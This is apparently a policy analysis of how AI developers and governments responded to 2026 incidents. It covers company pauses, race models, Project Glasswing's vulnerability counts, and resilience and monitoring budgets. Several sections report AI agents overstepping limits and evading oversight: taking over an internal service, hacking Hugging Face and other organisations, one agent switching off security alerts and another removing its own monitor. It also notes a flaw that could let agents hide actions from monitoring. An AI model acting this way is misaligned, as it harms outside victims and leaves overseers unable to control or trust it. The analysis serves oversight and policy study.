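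Nobody can count undetected incidents directly, but investigators could estimate them in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two groups search independently, the overlap between their lists shows how thorough each search was:

total incidents ≈ (number on the first list × number on the second list) / number on both.

When a company lists 80 incidents and outsiders find 10, the estimated total is about 100 if eight of those 10 are on the company's list, and about 200 if only four are. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same conspicuous cases. The method also requires the company to show its full list to someone independent, and California says that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for a more direct approach, which would let investigators search training data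 automatically to find out how often similar incidents occurred.

Timely warning of the largest dangers depends on whether small incidents keep coming first. OpenAI detected the Hugging Face breach too late to prevent it, but the breach did limited damage and prompted a great deal of scrutiny, so it gave useful warning of worse attacks. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, but the incidents of 2026 cannot disprove it, because all were mild enough for people to study afterwards.

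## Whether detected dangers led to action

OpenAI's responses to two incidents in July 2026 offer a rough test of Betts's view that leaders fail more often than the people who watch for danger. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service, and OpenAI was running evaluations again two days later. After agents broke into Hugging Face the next week, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. People knew both times that agents had escaped their limits. One obvious difference is that the Hugging Face breach harmed outsiders, but it was also a larger incident, so the comparison is inexact.

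If companies act firmly only after visible harm, the orthodox school is largely right. The other cases from 2026 point in both directions.

### A dropped pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's general pledge to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone leaves less careful rivals to set the pace. That same month, Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate AI research, so it dropped the pledge when the pledge was becoming more likely to require a pause.

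The change reopened an argument among people who work on AI safety. Critics said the field had spent much of its money and talent on conditional promises instead of pressing governments to slow AI development directly, for example through liability or a moratorium on new data centres. They argued that test results never became clear enough to trigger the promises. Defenders replied that governments had shown even less interest in an immediate slowdown, and that a pause in 2023 would have stopped useful research while preventing almost no risk. They also thought that testing models and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave and influenced laws such as California's SB 53.

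The critics have a strong case against unilateral promises to stop, but not against if-then commitments in general. OpenAI had promised safeguards while developing any Critical model. When signs emerged in August 2026 that Astra might be one, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many Astra jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. The commitment seems to have worked roughly as intended, perhaps because it required safeguards rather than an open-ended halt.

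### Promises that nobody made

Some critics propose "retroactive if-then commitments". They imagine a promise developers might have written in 2020, to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developers' goals. Models have since done these things or come close, and no general pause followed. The critics argue that companies should act as if they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

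The proposal addresses a real danger, that people get used to each milestone as models pass it. But it is weak evidence that anyone broke a promise, because nobody made the promise, and a person writing it today can choose milestones that models have already passed. People may also have good reasons to worry less about a milestone once models reach it. For example, a model that deceives testers clumsily in a contrived setting is less dangerous than the one people may have pictured in 2020. Before a model reaches a milestone, developers could write down what evidence would justify continuing past it. That would make it easier to tell whether people had learned something or become complacent.

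### The pauses of 2026

The table lists four cases in which a company stopped or held back work.

| Action | Trigger | Length and outcome | Harm beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks. The largest planned run waited until 28 August | Agents had hacked Hugging Face and four other services |
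| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 11 days. Training resumed without internet access | No known damage from this escape |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its limits in tests | Cancelled October release. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | None known from this model |
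| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments (announced 31 August) | Followed breaches during cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Models had breached three organisations |

The August pause came too late to protect the victims. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they included four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

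OpenAI also changed how it responds when its monitoring finds something. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, staff on call had advised that an evaluation could continue after an alert. Pausing is now the default, so staff no longer have to choose to interrupt expensive work because of a doubtful warning. This small-scale if-then commitment could have mattered in July, when the agents' main message board ran for more than two days before the attack began, but it still depends on the monitoring to raise the alert.

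The September pause followed a much smaller incident, in which an agent used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI said it contained the problem. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. The pause therefore gave OpenAI new information, which is what makes waiting worthwhile in the theory of quasi-option value.

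Whether the 11-day pause was long enough is less clear. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to a company post cited in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three days earlier, the company had written in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation. Two days after training resumed, one of OpenAI's agents switched off security alerts, and three days after that another removed its own monitor.

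OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that in a pilot review earlier in the year, evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

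OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against the orthodox view, because the company acted on test results before the public had the model. In November OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding a model back to meet safety standards. It probably gave up little commercially, since a successor was on sale within weeks. Anthropic later decided to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, which also shows that a company can act without a new incident to prompt it. But both decisions came after a summer of break-ins, so neither shows what the companies would have done if nothing had gone wrong.

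### A model in which disasters do not stop the race

Some economists expect competitors to keep racing even after a serious accident. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as the United States and China, competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The game ends when one of them deploys. Let V be the value of a safe system, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and S the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. If the system is unsafe, both players lose D. Then

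first player's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
second player's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. When a player compares going first with going second, it cancels, and going first is better whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

D no longer appears, so a bigger catastrophe does not make anyone more patient. Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), V is 100, I is 10 and π is one half.

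| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Payoff from going first | Payoff from going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 400 | −160 | −200 | 40 |

Both players expect to lose, but each would rather go first. With a loss of 200, going first is better than going second once V exceeds 20, but the first player expects to gain overall only if V exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

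He concludes that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes people expect worse ones, will not stop the race by itself and may even speed it up. If each player thinks its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 60. If a warning shot then doubles the feared loss to 400, the advantage rises to 80, because each player is more anxious to stop its rival from making the decision.

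The result changes if the first player faces a penalty that its rival does not share. Suppose it must pay an extra amount P if its system proves unsafe. P does not cancel, and going first is better only if

V > (I + (1 − π)P) / ((1 − 2S)π).

When the winner takes everything, a penalty of P = 2D raises this threshold to the point where deployment benefits the two players jointly. In the example, P is 400 and the threshold rises from 20 to 420. Tan admits that nobody could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty still raises the threshold, though, and he thinks liability would work best for disasters that society survives. Sharing the prize would also raise the threshold to 420 if the second player received about 48 per cent of the value.

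Tan wants developers to deposit the penalty beforehand, because no court could collect it after human extinction. They would forfeit the deposit if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his formula, however, developers pay the penalty only when the system is unsafe. If they were certain to lose the deposit by deploying without a certificate, it would need to be only 2(1 − π)D, which is 200 in the example instead of 400. Even that could be more than any company can pay, and a player who expects total dominance might give up the deposit willingly.

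### Whether the pauses count against the model

Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. In the example, both players would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than anything in the table. It therefore matters whether a player can expect its rival to hold back too. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to profits prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will give way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two players who make a single choice, but argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Tan replies to such results that his game starts when the race is under way and a rival's acceleration is a given.

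The pauses of 2026 do not refute his model, because no company was deciding whether to deploy a system that would end the competition. Short pauses also put a developer only slightly behind. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every four months, a developer that stops completely for two weeks falls behind by about 8 per cent on that measure. After a six-month stop, its rival's models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its own. OpenAI's pauses were short and partial, so they are weak evidence about what it would do if stopping might mean losing the lead.

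They do count against a broader conclusion that people sometimes draw from the model, that warning shots cannot change behaviour. Tan treats a warning shot mainly as information about D, the size of a possible catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach also gave OpenAI information about π, because it showed that the company's containment methods were worse than it had thought. In Tan's equation, if both players lower their estimate of π from one half to one tenth, the threshold for going first rises from 20 to 100, and the advantage of going first disappears in the example. An accident can therefore slow a race if developers learn from it that their own systems are unsafe, although a developer that thinks only its rival is careless will still hurry.

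Some of the costs also fell on OpenAI alone. It lost research time and had to rebuild its systems, and it could expect lawsuits such as the one California later brought. These costs work like P, so a pause to avoid another breach fits the model fairly well.

### What makes action likelier

On this evidence, the orthodox school is only partly right about 2026. Company leaders usually acted once they accepted that their systems were dangerous, but often after harm had occurred, and they resumed within weeks. Governments did less. The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty under it, and in Tan's terms P is still zero.

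Visible harm preceded most of the pauses and is the best supported of their possible causes, but relying on it means waiting until harm has occurred. Prior commitments helped when they prescribed a specific, manageable step, such as extra monitoring for a Critical model or a pause when staff cannot clear an alert. Anthropic's broad promise to stop unilaterally did not last. A government that wants developers to keep such a promise would have to impose the same requirement on their rivals.

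A secure lead should make waiting easier. In Tan's model, a leader who can verify that its rival is far behind can ignore the race for a while, and one of the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay depends on such a lead. But information about a rival's progress can also cause a last-minute sprint, if the player behind learns that the leader is nearly ready. Companies also conceal a lot, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that the longer a firm can keep new capabilities internal, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an agreement to slow down. OpenAI's three-week silence about resuming training was harmless in this respect, because it had not agreed with anyone to stay paused. Under a joint pause, the same silence could give one company a three-week advantage, so evaluators inside each company would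 need permission to tell the other companies immediately when training restarts.

Liability has the strongest theoretical support but the least evidence. California sued OpenAI after both of the company's pauses had ended, and no court has yet decided what a developer owes when its agents escape.

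## Which harms resilience can absorb

The company pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and most came after harm had occurred, so a hedging strategy has to assume that some dangerous capabilities will not be contained. Critics object that resilience can absorb the resulting harm only if there are survivors, time to adapt and defences that can keep up with the threat. Most past disasters met these conditions, but some harms from AI might not.

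### Three questions about a harm

Whether resilience is enough depends on the answers to three questions.

- **Can people recover what they lose?** A hospital can restore its records from a copy, but it cannot bring back a patient who died while they were unavailable. A society can survive many deaths if enough people and institutions remain to rebuild.
- **How fast does the harm spread?** A defence that takes a year is useful against a harm that builds up over ten years, but not against one that peaks in a month.
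- **Do attackers or defenders gain more from the same capability?** A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them.

The table gives rough answers for four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Can people recover? | How fast does it spread? | Who gains more from the same capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Usually, if backups survive | Minutes to weeks | Defenders if they repair quickly, otherwise attackers |
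| Engineered pathogen | Society usually can, but the dead cannot | Weeks to months | Probably attackers |
| Loss of control over AI | Only while people can still shut the system down | Possibly hours | Whoever has the more capable AI and more computers |
| Gradual dependence on AI | Yes at first, then less as skills disappear | Years | There is no attacker |

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

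The best evidence on resilience comes from cyberattack, where Anthropic has tried giving defenders a powerful model first. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

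Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

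Repairs were much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches, with data from 33 organisations. If each patch repaired one flaw, the patches fixed about 7 per cent of the total.

Organisations that control their own code did best. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as in a version two releases earlier. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. On average, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch.

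Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for open-source software. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| AI models identify a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside firms review it | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirm it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |

The stages do not form a single sequence, because about 63 per cent of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September. They therefore patched about 208 more in eight weeks. At that pace they would need over three years to deal with the reports still open in November, although some of those will not need a patch.

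Critics doubt that the findings were as dangerous as Anthropic implied. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severely. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, and found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to the company. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds details and asks people to trust it. These are good reasons to discount the headline totals, but the critics and Anthropic agree that people can now find flaws much faster than they can repair them.

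### From a released patch to a protected hospital

A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, and Anthropic's count doesn't track what happens after release. Software makers that can update their users automatically act fast. When a researcher reported in October that someone could forge website certificates with a set of badly made keys, Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Hospitals often have to test updates on equipment that patients depend on, utilities may have to wait for planned maintenance, and a small public agency may have only one technician. There are few good figures for how long such organisations take. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open models who says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week.

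The number of patches has also grown. Hackaday reported that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. An overstretched hospital can at least set priorities, because only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 are on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to have used. Some of those are very urgent, and the government gave federal agencies three days to repair one.

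Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that an open-weight model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Criminals have begun to do something similar. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google discovered an operation that needed no human to turn a new patch into an attack.

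A simple model shows how the same tool can make one organisation safer and another less safe. Suppose its software has N flaws, attackers and defenders each have an independent chance p of finding any one of them, and defenders install a repair in time for a fraction f of the flaws they find. Then

flaws that attackers can use = N × p × (1 − p × f).

Now suppose there are 100 flaws, and a better model raises p from 0.3 to 0.9 for both sides.

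| Share of repairs installed in time | Usable flaws before | Usable flaws after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 17 |
| 20% | 28 | 74 |

In this example, the better model makes an organisation safer only if the organisation installs more than five in six repairs in time. The result is worse if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws. With complete overlap, even the faster organisation goes from 3 usable flaws to 9. VulnCheck counted more than 1,600 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, so overlap does occur. A head start is especially valuable when findings overlap, because it lets defenders install more repairs before attackers look.

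Offline backups, restricted access and detailed logs can limit the damage from a software flaw even before a patch exists. Attackers exploited one such flaw in VMware's vCenter, which companies use to manage their servers, for more than two months before there was a fix. Because these protections don't depend on patches, they are the better investment for organisations that will always patch slowly.

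### How much time restricting a model buys

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time until somebody else offers the same capability without safeguards. The lag of open-weight models is a rough measure of that time. Estimates from 2026 vary with the method:

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General capability since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
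| Epoch AI, October | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General benchmark scores of two models | 93 and 177 days |

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the general estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's later estimate is in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The newest figures are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

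The British estimate, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no active defenders, so the test does not show how either model would fare against a well-protected company. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

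AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match Mythos Preview's recent jump in ability on the usual schedule. Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, The Decoder reported. Defenders may therefore have had more time than the usual lag allows, but theft of the weights or a careless rival could have ended their advantage early.

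Organisations that received access later had a shorter head start. If an open-weight model had matched Mythos after the usual lag, counted from 7 April, defenders would have had roughly the following time:

| When the organisation gained access | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| April | 4 months | 7 months |
| June | 2 months | 5 months |
| October | None, 2 months too late | 1 month |

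These months are enough for some defences but not for others.

| Defence | Time it needs | Does it fit within 4 to 7 months? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one serious open-source flaw | About 2 weeks on average | Yes |
| The usual wait before publishing a flaw's details | Up to 90 days | Yes, with 1 to 4 months left to install the repair |
| Patching the open-source flaws already reported | Over 3 years at the autumn's pace | No |
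| Developing and authorising a vaccine | Almost 11 months for Covid-19 | No |

Restriction therefore gives software makers useful time if they are ready to use it, but it doesn't give a hospital enough time to replace its old systems. Shorter delays can still help. The developer of GLM-5.3 held back the weights for two weeks while trusted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Maintainers need about that long to patch one serious flaw.

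Delay also has a downside for defenders, who use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence against OpenAI's agents. In October a wave of critical flaws strained the specialists who respond to cyberattacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders his support for open models in light of that wave, but thinks the strain looks like a sign that the system is working.

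### Pathogens, loss of control and dependence

Faster research helps less against an engineered pathogen than against a software flaw. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time for the Covid-19 vaccines, so an AI system that designed a vaccine instantly would save little time. Vaccines also can't reach everyone overnight the way a browser update can.

Society can still absorb a good deal if protection is in place beforehand. An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose that number is 3, masks cut transmission by 40 per cent, and cleaner indoor air cuts what remains by 45 per cent. The number falls to

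3 × 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.99,

which is just enough to stop the growth. The figures are illustrative, but they show how measures that are too weak alone can work together, even before doctors have identified the disease. They depend on stocks of masks and on people's willingness to wear them. Workers who run power, water and food supplies need protection first, because a society that loses those services may be unable to make or distribute a vaccine.

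Loss of control over an AI system can be mild or total. The incidents of 2026 were recoverable because people could still cut off the agents and repair what they had damaged. A more capable system, unlike a storm, might attack the backups and interfere with the recovery. Defenders might also hesitate to use AI tools related to it. Resilience helps against such a system while it controls few computers, but if it can prevent people from shutting it down, they can no longer recover.

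Gradual dependence on AI leaves plenty of time to respond, but no single event forces anyone to do so. Suppose a hospital needs half its staff to know how to work without AI. All of them do at first, but the hospital stops teaching the skill, and each year a fifth of those who have it leave and are replaced by people who don't. After three years 51 per cent still have it, and after four years 41 per cent. Each year looks much like the last, but soon after the third the hospital can no longer go back to working without AI. Regular drills would prevent this at modest cost, so dependence may be the harm that resilience handles best, if managers start the drills before they need the skill.

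### The dispute over speed

How much resilience can achieve depends on how long society has to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. They distinguish between developing new methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products, which requires organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

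The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to take over AI research inside the leading companies. Those companies would not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI, so capabilities could advance quickly while the rest of the economy looked much the same.

Glasswing gives each side some support. The ability to find flaws improved enormously within months, but repairs went only as fast as human institutions could make them. This makes slow diffusion less reassuring, because defenders have budgets, procurement rules and patients to look after, while criminals can adopt a new tool as soon as they get it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect powerful capabilities to become public within months.

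Suppose a resilience programme takes five years, progresses at a steady rate, and would eventually halve the damage from a given attack. The programme will be complete if the dangerous capability arrives in ten years, but it will prevent only 20 per cent of the damage if the capability arrives in two.

On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, governments should favour long-term investments in resilience and avoid restrictions that give up benefits to gain a few months. On the AI Futures Project's view, they should prioritise protections that work within a year, such as isolating the most capable models and securing their weights, and prepare the means to slow development. Neither view justifies postponing resilience, because a programme that starts late may accomplish nothing if time is short.

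Faster progress could also shorten or lengthen the lag. The four-month lag Edwards and Emberson found corresponded to 8 points on Epoch's capability index. If the leading developers' models improved twice as fast and the gap stayed at 8 points, open-weight models would trail by only two months. But if the leaders kept their best research tools to themselves, they might pull further ahead, and restriction would then give more time.

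### Harms that only prevention can address

Resilience cannot help when a harm destroys the means of recovery or is complete before anyone can respond. An AI system that people can no longer shut down is the clearest example. Another would be a pathogen so deadly and contagious that essential services collapse before protection reaches their workers. Resilience can absorb most cyberattacks, though one that disabled power and water across a country for months, along with the equipment needed to repair them, could come close to being unrecoverable.

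The critics of resilience are right about these harms, but their objection does not rule out hedging, because some preventive measures do not require a warning. Developers can isolate every advanced model and protect its weights, and suppliers can screen every DNA order. A standing rule against publishing the weights of models above a certain level of general capability would not require anyone to detect a specific danger either. Such a rule faces the objections to restrictions that sacrifice benefits, and is justified only if some catastrophes are judged likely enough to outweigh the loss.

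Dependence on AI can turn a recoverable harm into one that only prevention can address. A government can order a dangerous system switched off and accept the disruption if power stations and hospitals can run without AI for a week. But if they would fail within an hour, the order could kill people, and officials may hesitate until they can no longer control the system.

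## How to divide effort between monitoring and hedging

Preparing hospitals to manage without AI for a week and improving tests of new models both draw on the same government budget. Reformists would spend most of it on detection, while supporters of hedging would spend more on resilience and response capacity. A short calculation shows what their disagreement depends on.

### What each improvement saves

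Suppose the expected loss from some danger is 10 if no warning ever helps. A warning prevents the loss only if people detect the danger in time (probability 0.4), act on what they have found (0.5), and take action that works (0.8). Then

expected loss = 10 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 8.4.

These numbers, like those in the later examples, are illustrative. The lesson lies in how the quantities combine.

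| Improvement | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring raises detection from 0.4 to 0.6 | 7.60 | 0.80 |
| Resilience cuts the remaining loss by a tenth | 7.56 | 0.84 |
| Response capacity raises the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.8 | 7.44 | 0.96 |
| Monitoring and resilience together | 6.84 | 1.56 |
| Monitoring and response capacity together | 6.16 | 2.24 |

Monitoring and response capacity complement each other. The improvement in detection saves 0.8 when people act on half of what they detect, and 1.28 when they act on 80 per cent. Monitoring and resilience partly substitute for each other, because resilience leaves less damage for a warning to prevent. Once resilience has cut the damage by a tenth, the same improvement in detection saves 0.72 instead of 0.8.

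Response capacity saves more than monitoring here only because the chance of action rises by more points than the chance of detection. If the chance of action also rose by 20 points, the saving would be 0.64. Because the three chances multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth of its current value saves the same amount, 0.16. Planners should therefore ask which one they can raise by a tenth for the least money.

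The choice between detection and resilience depends heavily on how often people act.

| Chance that people act on a detected danger | Saving from better detection | Saving from resilience |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

Detection is the better investment if that chance is above about 52 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure for AI. OpenAI took months to find some of its 2026 incidents, and most of that year's pauses followed visible harm, so both detection and action had room to improve.

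Some resilience measures also give people more time to act. If better-protected systems slow an attack enough to raise the chance that action works from 0.8 to 0.9, the improvement in detection saves 0.81, slightly more than it did without resilience. Measures that slow harm can therefore make monitoring more valuable, while measures that only limit or repair damage make it less valuable.

### Spreading the money

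Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, reach a similar rule about proportional changes. They divide humanity's defences into three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and resilience, which lets some people survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery. Halving any of the three halves p, so planners should look for the cheapest halving.

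The cheapest improvements to each layer usually come first, so a large budget should cover all three. Suppose the first halving of each probability costs $1 million, the second $4 million and the third $16 million. With $15 million, planners can halve all three probabilities twice, which divides the risk by 64. If they spend everything on one layer, they can afford only two halvings, which divide the risk by four.

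The exception is a layer that is almost certain to fail. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, people could do little to stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the danger from an AI system that rapidly improves itself could grow in very few steps, and that the system could deliberately pursue survivors. If they are right, response and resilience would both be weak against it, and prevention would probably be the best use of money. They acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers, and the first calculation shows that these interactions can change the answer.

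Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention has the largest expected benefit against existential risk. But Mengesha argues that extra effort may achieve more if it goes to coordinating responses, because AI companies and governments have done so little of this.

The proposed remedy is a registry of response plans. A public authority would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. For each scenario, AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating which signs would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Officials would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies could also post a bond, which they would lose if the signs they listed appeared and they failed to act.

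Like if-then commitments, these plans do not require people to agree about the danger, and they show each participant what the others would do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each doubted that the others would contribute.

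A registry would mainly raise the chance of action, so it would be more useful if detection were good. Mengesha does not estimate how much it would help. Companies have reasons to resist, because they would bear much of the cost of a benefit everyone shares, and because vague plans leave them freer to bargain with regulators. A government that wants such a registry would probably have to pay for it and make filing compulsory.

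### False alarms

The calculation so far leaves out false alarms, which can lead a government to delay a harmless model or switch off a useful one. Suppose a false alarm occurs with probability 0.3 and each needless response causes a loss of 2. When response capacity raises the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.8, people also act on more false alarms, which adds an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.18. The net saving falls from 0.96 to 0.78, which is less than the 0.84 from resilience.

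Suppose a monitoring test gives each model a danger score, and the scores of harmless and harmful models form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Statisticians write d′ ("d-prime") for the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the score does not help distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

With a d′ of 1, testers who catch 40 per cent of harmful models raise a false alarm on 10.5 per cent of harmless ones. They can catch 60 per cent by raising the alarm at a lower score, but false alarms rise to 23 per cent. A better test, with a d′ of 1.5, would catch 60 per cent without extra false alarms. Spending on monitoring therefore does more good if it improves the tests than if it only makes testers quicker to raise the alarm.

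Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility, while missed detections let harm build up. Suppose raising the detection rate from 0.4 to 0.6 also produces more false alarms, which cut the chance that leaders act on a warning from 1/2 to 1/3. The chance that a threat is detected and acted on stays at 0.2, because 0.4 × 1/2 equals 0.6 × 1/3.

### When to restrict, wait or permit

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses this kind of model, known as signal detection theory, to work out when regulators should let test results decide. They can make two kinds of error. A type-I error restricts a harmless innovation, and a type-II error permits a harmful one. The best policy depends on the ratio of their expected costs:

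ratio = (chance of harmless × cost of restricting it) / (chance of harmful × cost of permitting it).

Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. If the scores of harmless models centre on zero, regulators should restrict any model that scores above

ln(ratio) / d′ + d′ / 2.

Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being harmful, restricting a harmless model causes a loss of 100, and permitting a harmful one causes a loss of 1,000. The ratio of these losses, weighted by probability, is (0.95 × 100) / (0.05 × 1,000) = 1.9. With a d′ of 2, the best threshold catches 75 per cent of harmful models and restricts 9 per cent of harmless ones. If permitting a harmful model causes a loss of 10,000, the best threshold is lower and catches 97 per cent of harmful models, but it also restricts 43 per cent of harmless ones.

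At extreme ratios the best threshold is so low or so high that the test result almost never changes the decision. Regulators should then restrict or permit at once. In between, they should wait and monitor. Kaivanto sets no fixed boundaries, because they depend on d′ and on how small a chance of a surprising result regulators are willing to ignore. If they ignore a chance of 1 per cent, the formulas lead to these ranges:

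| Quality of the test (d′) | Restrict at once if the ratio is | Wait and monitor if the ratio is | Permit at once if the ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1 | No such range | Above 1 |
| 0.5 | Below 0.28 | 0.28 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |
| 1 | Below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17 | Above 17 |
| 2 | Below 0.0013 | 0.0013 to 775 | Above 775 |

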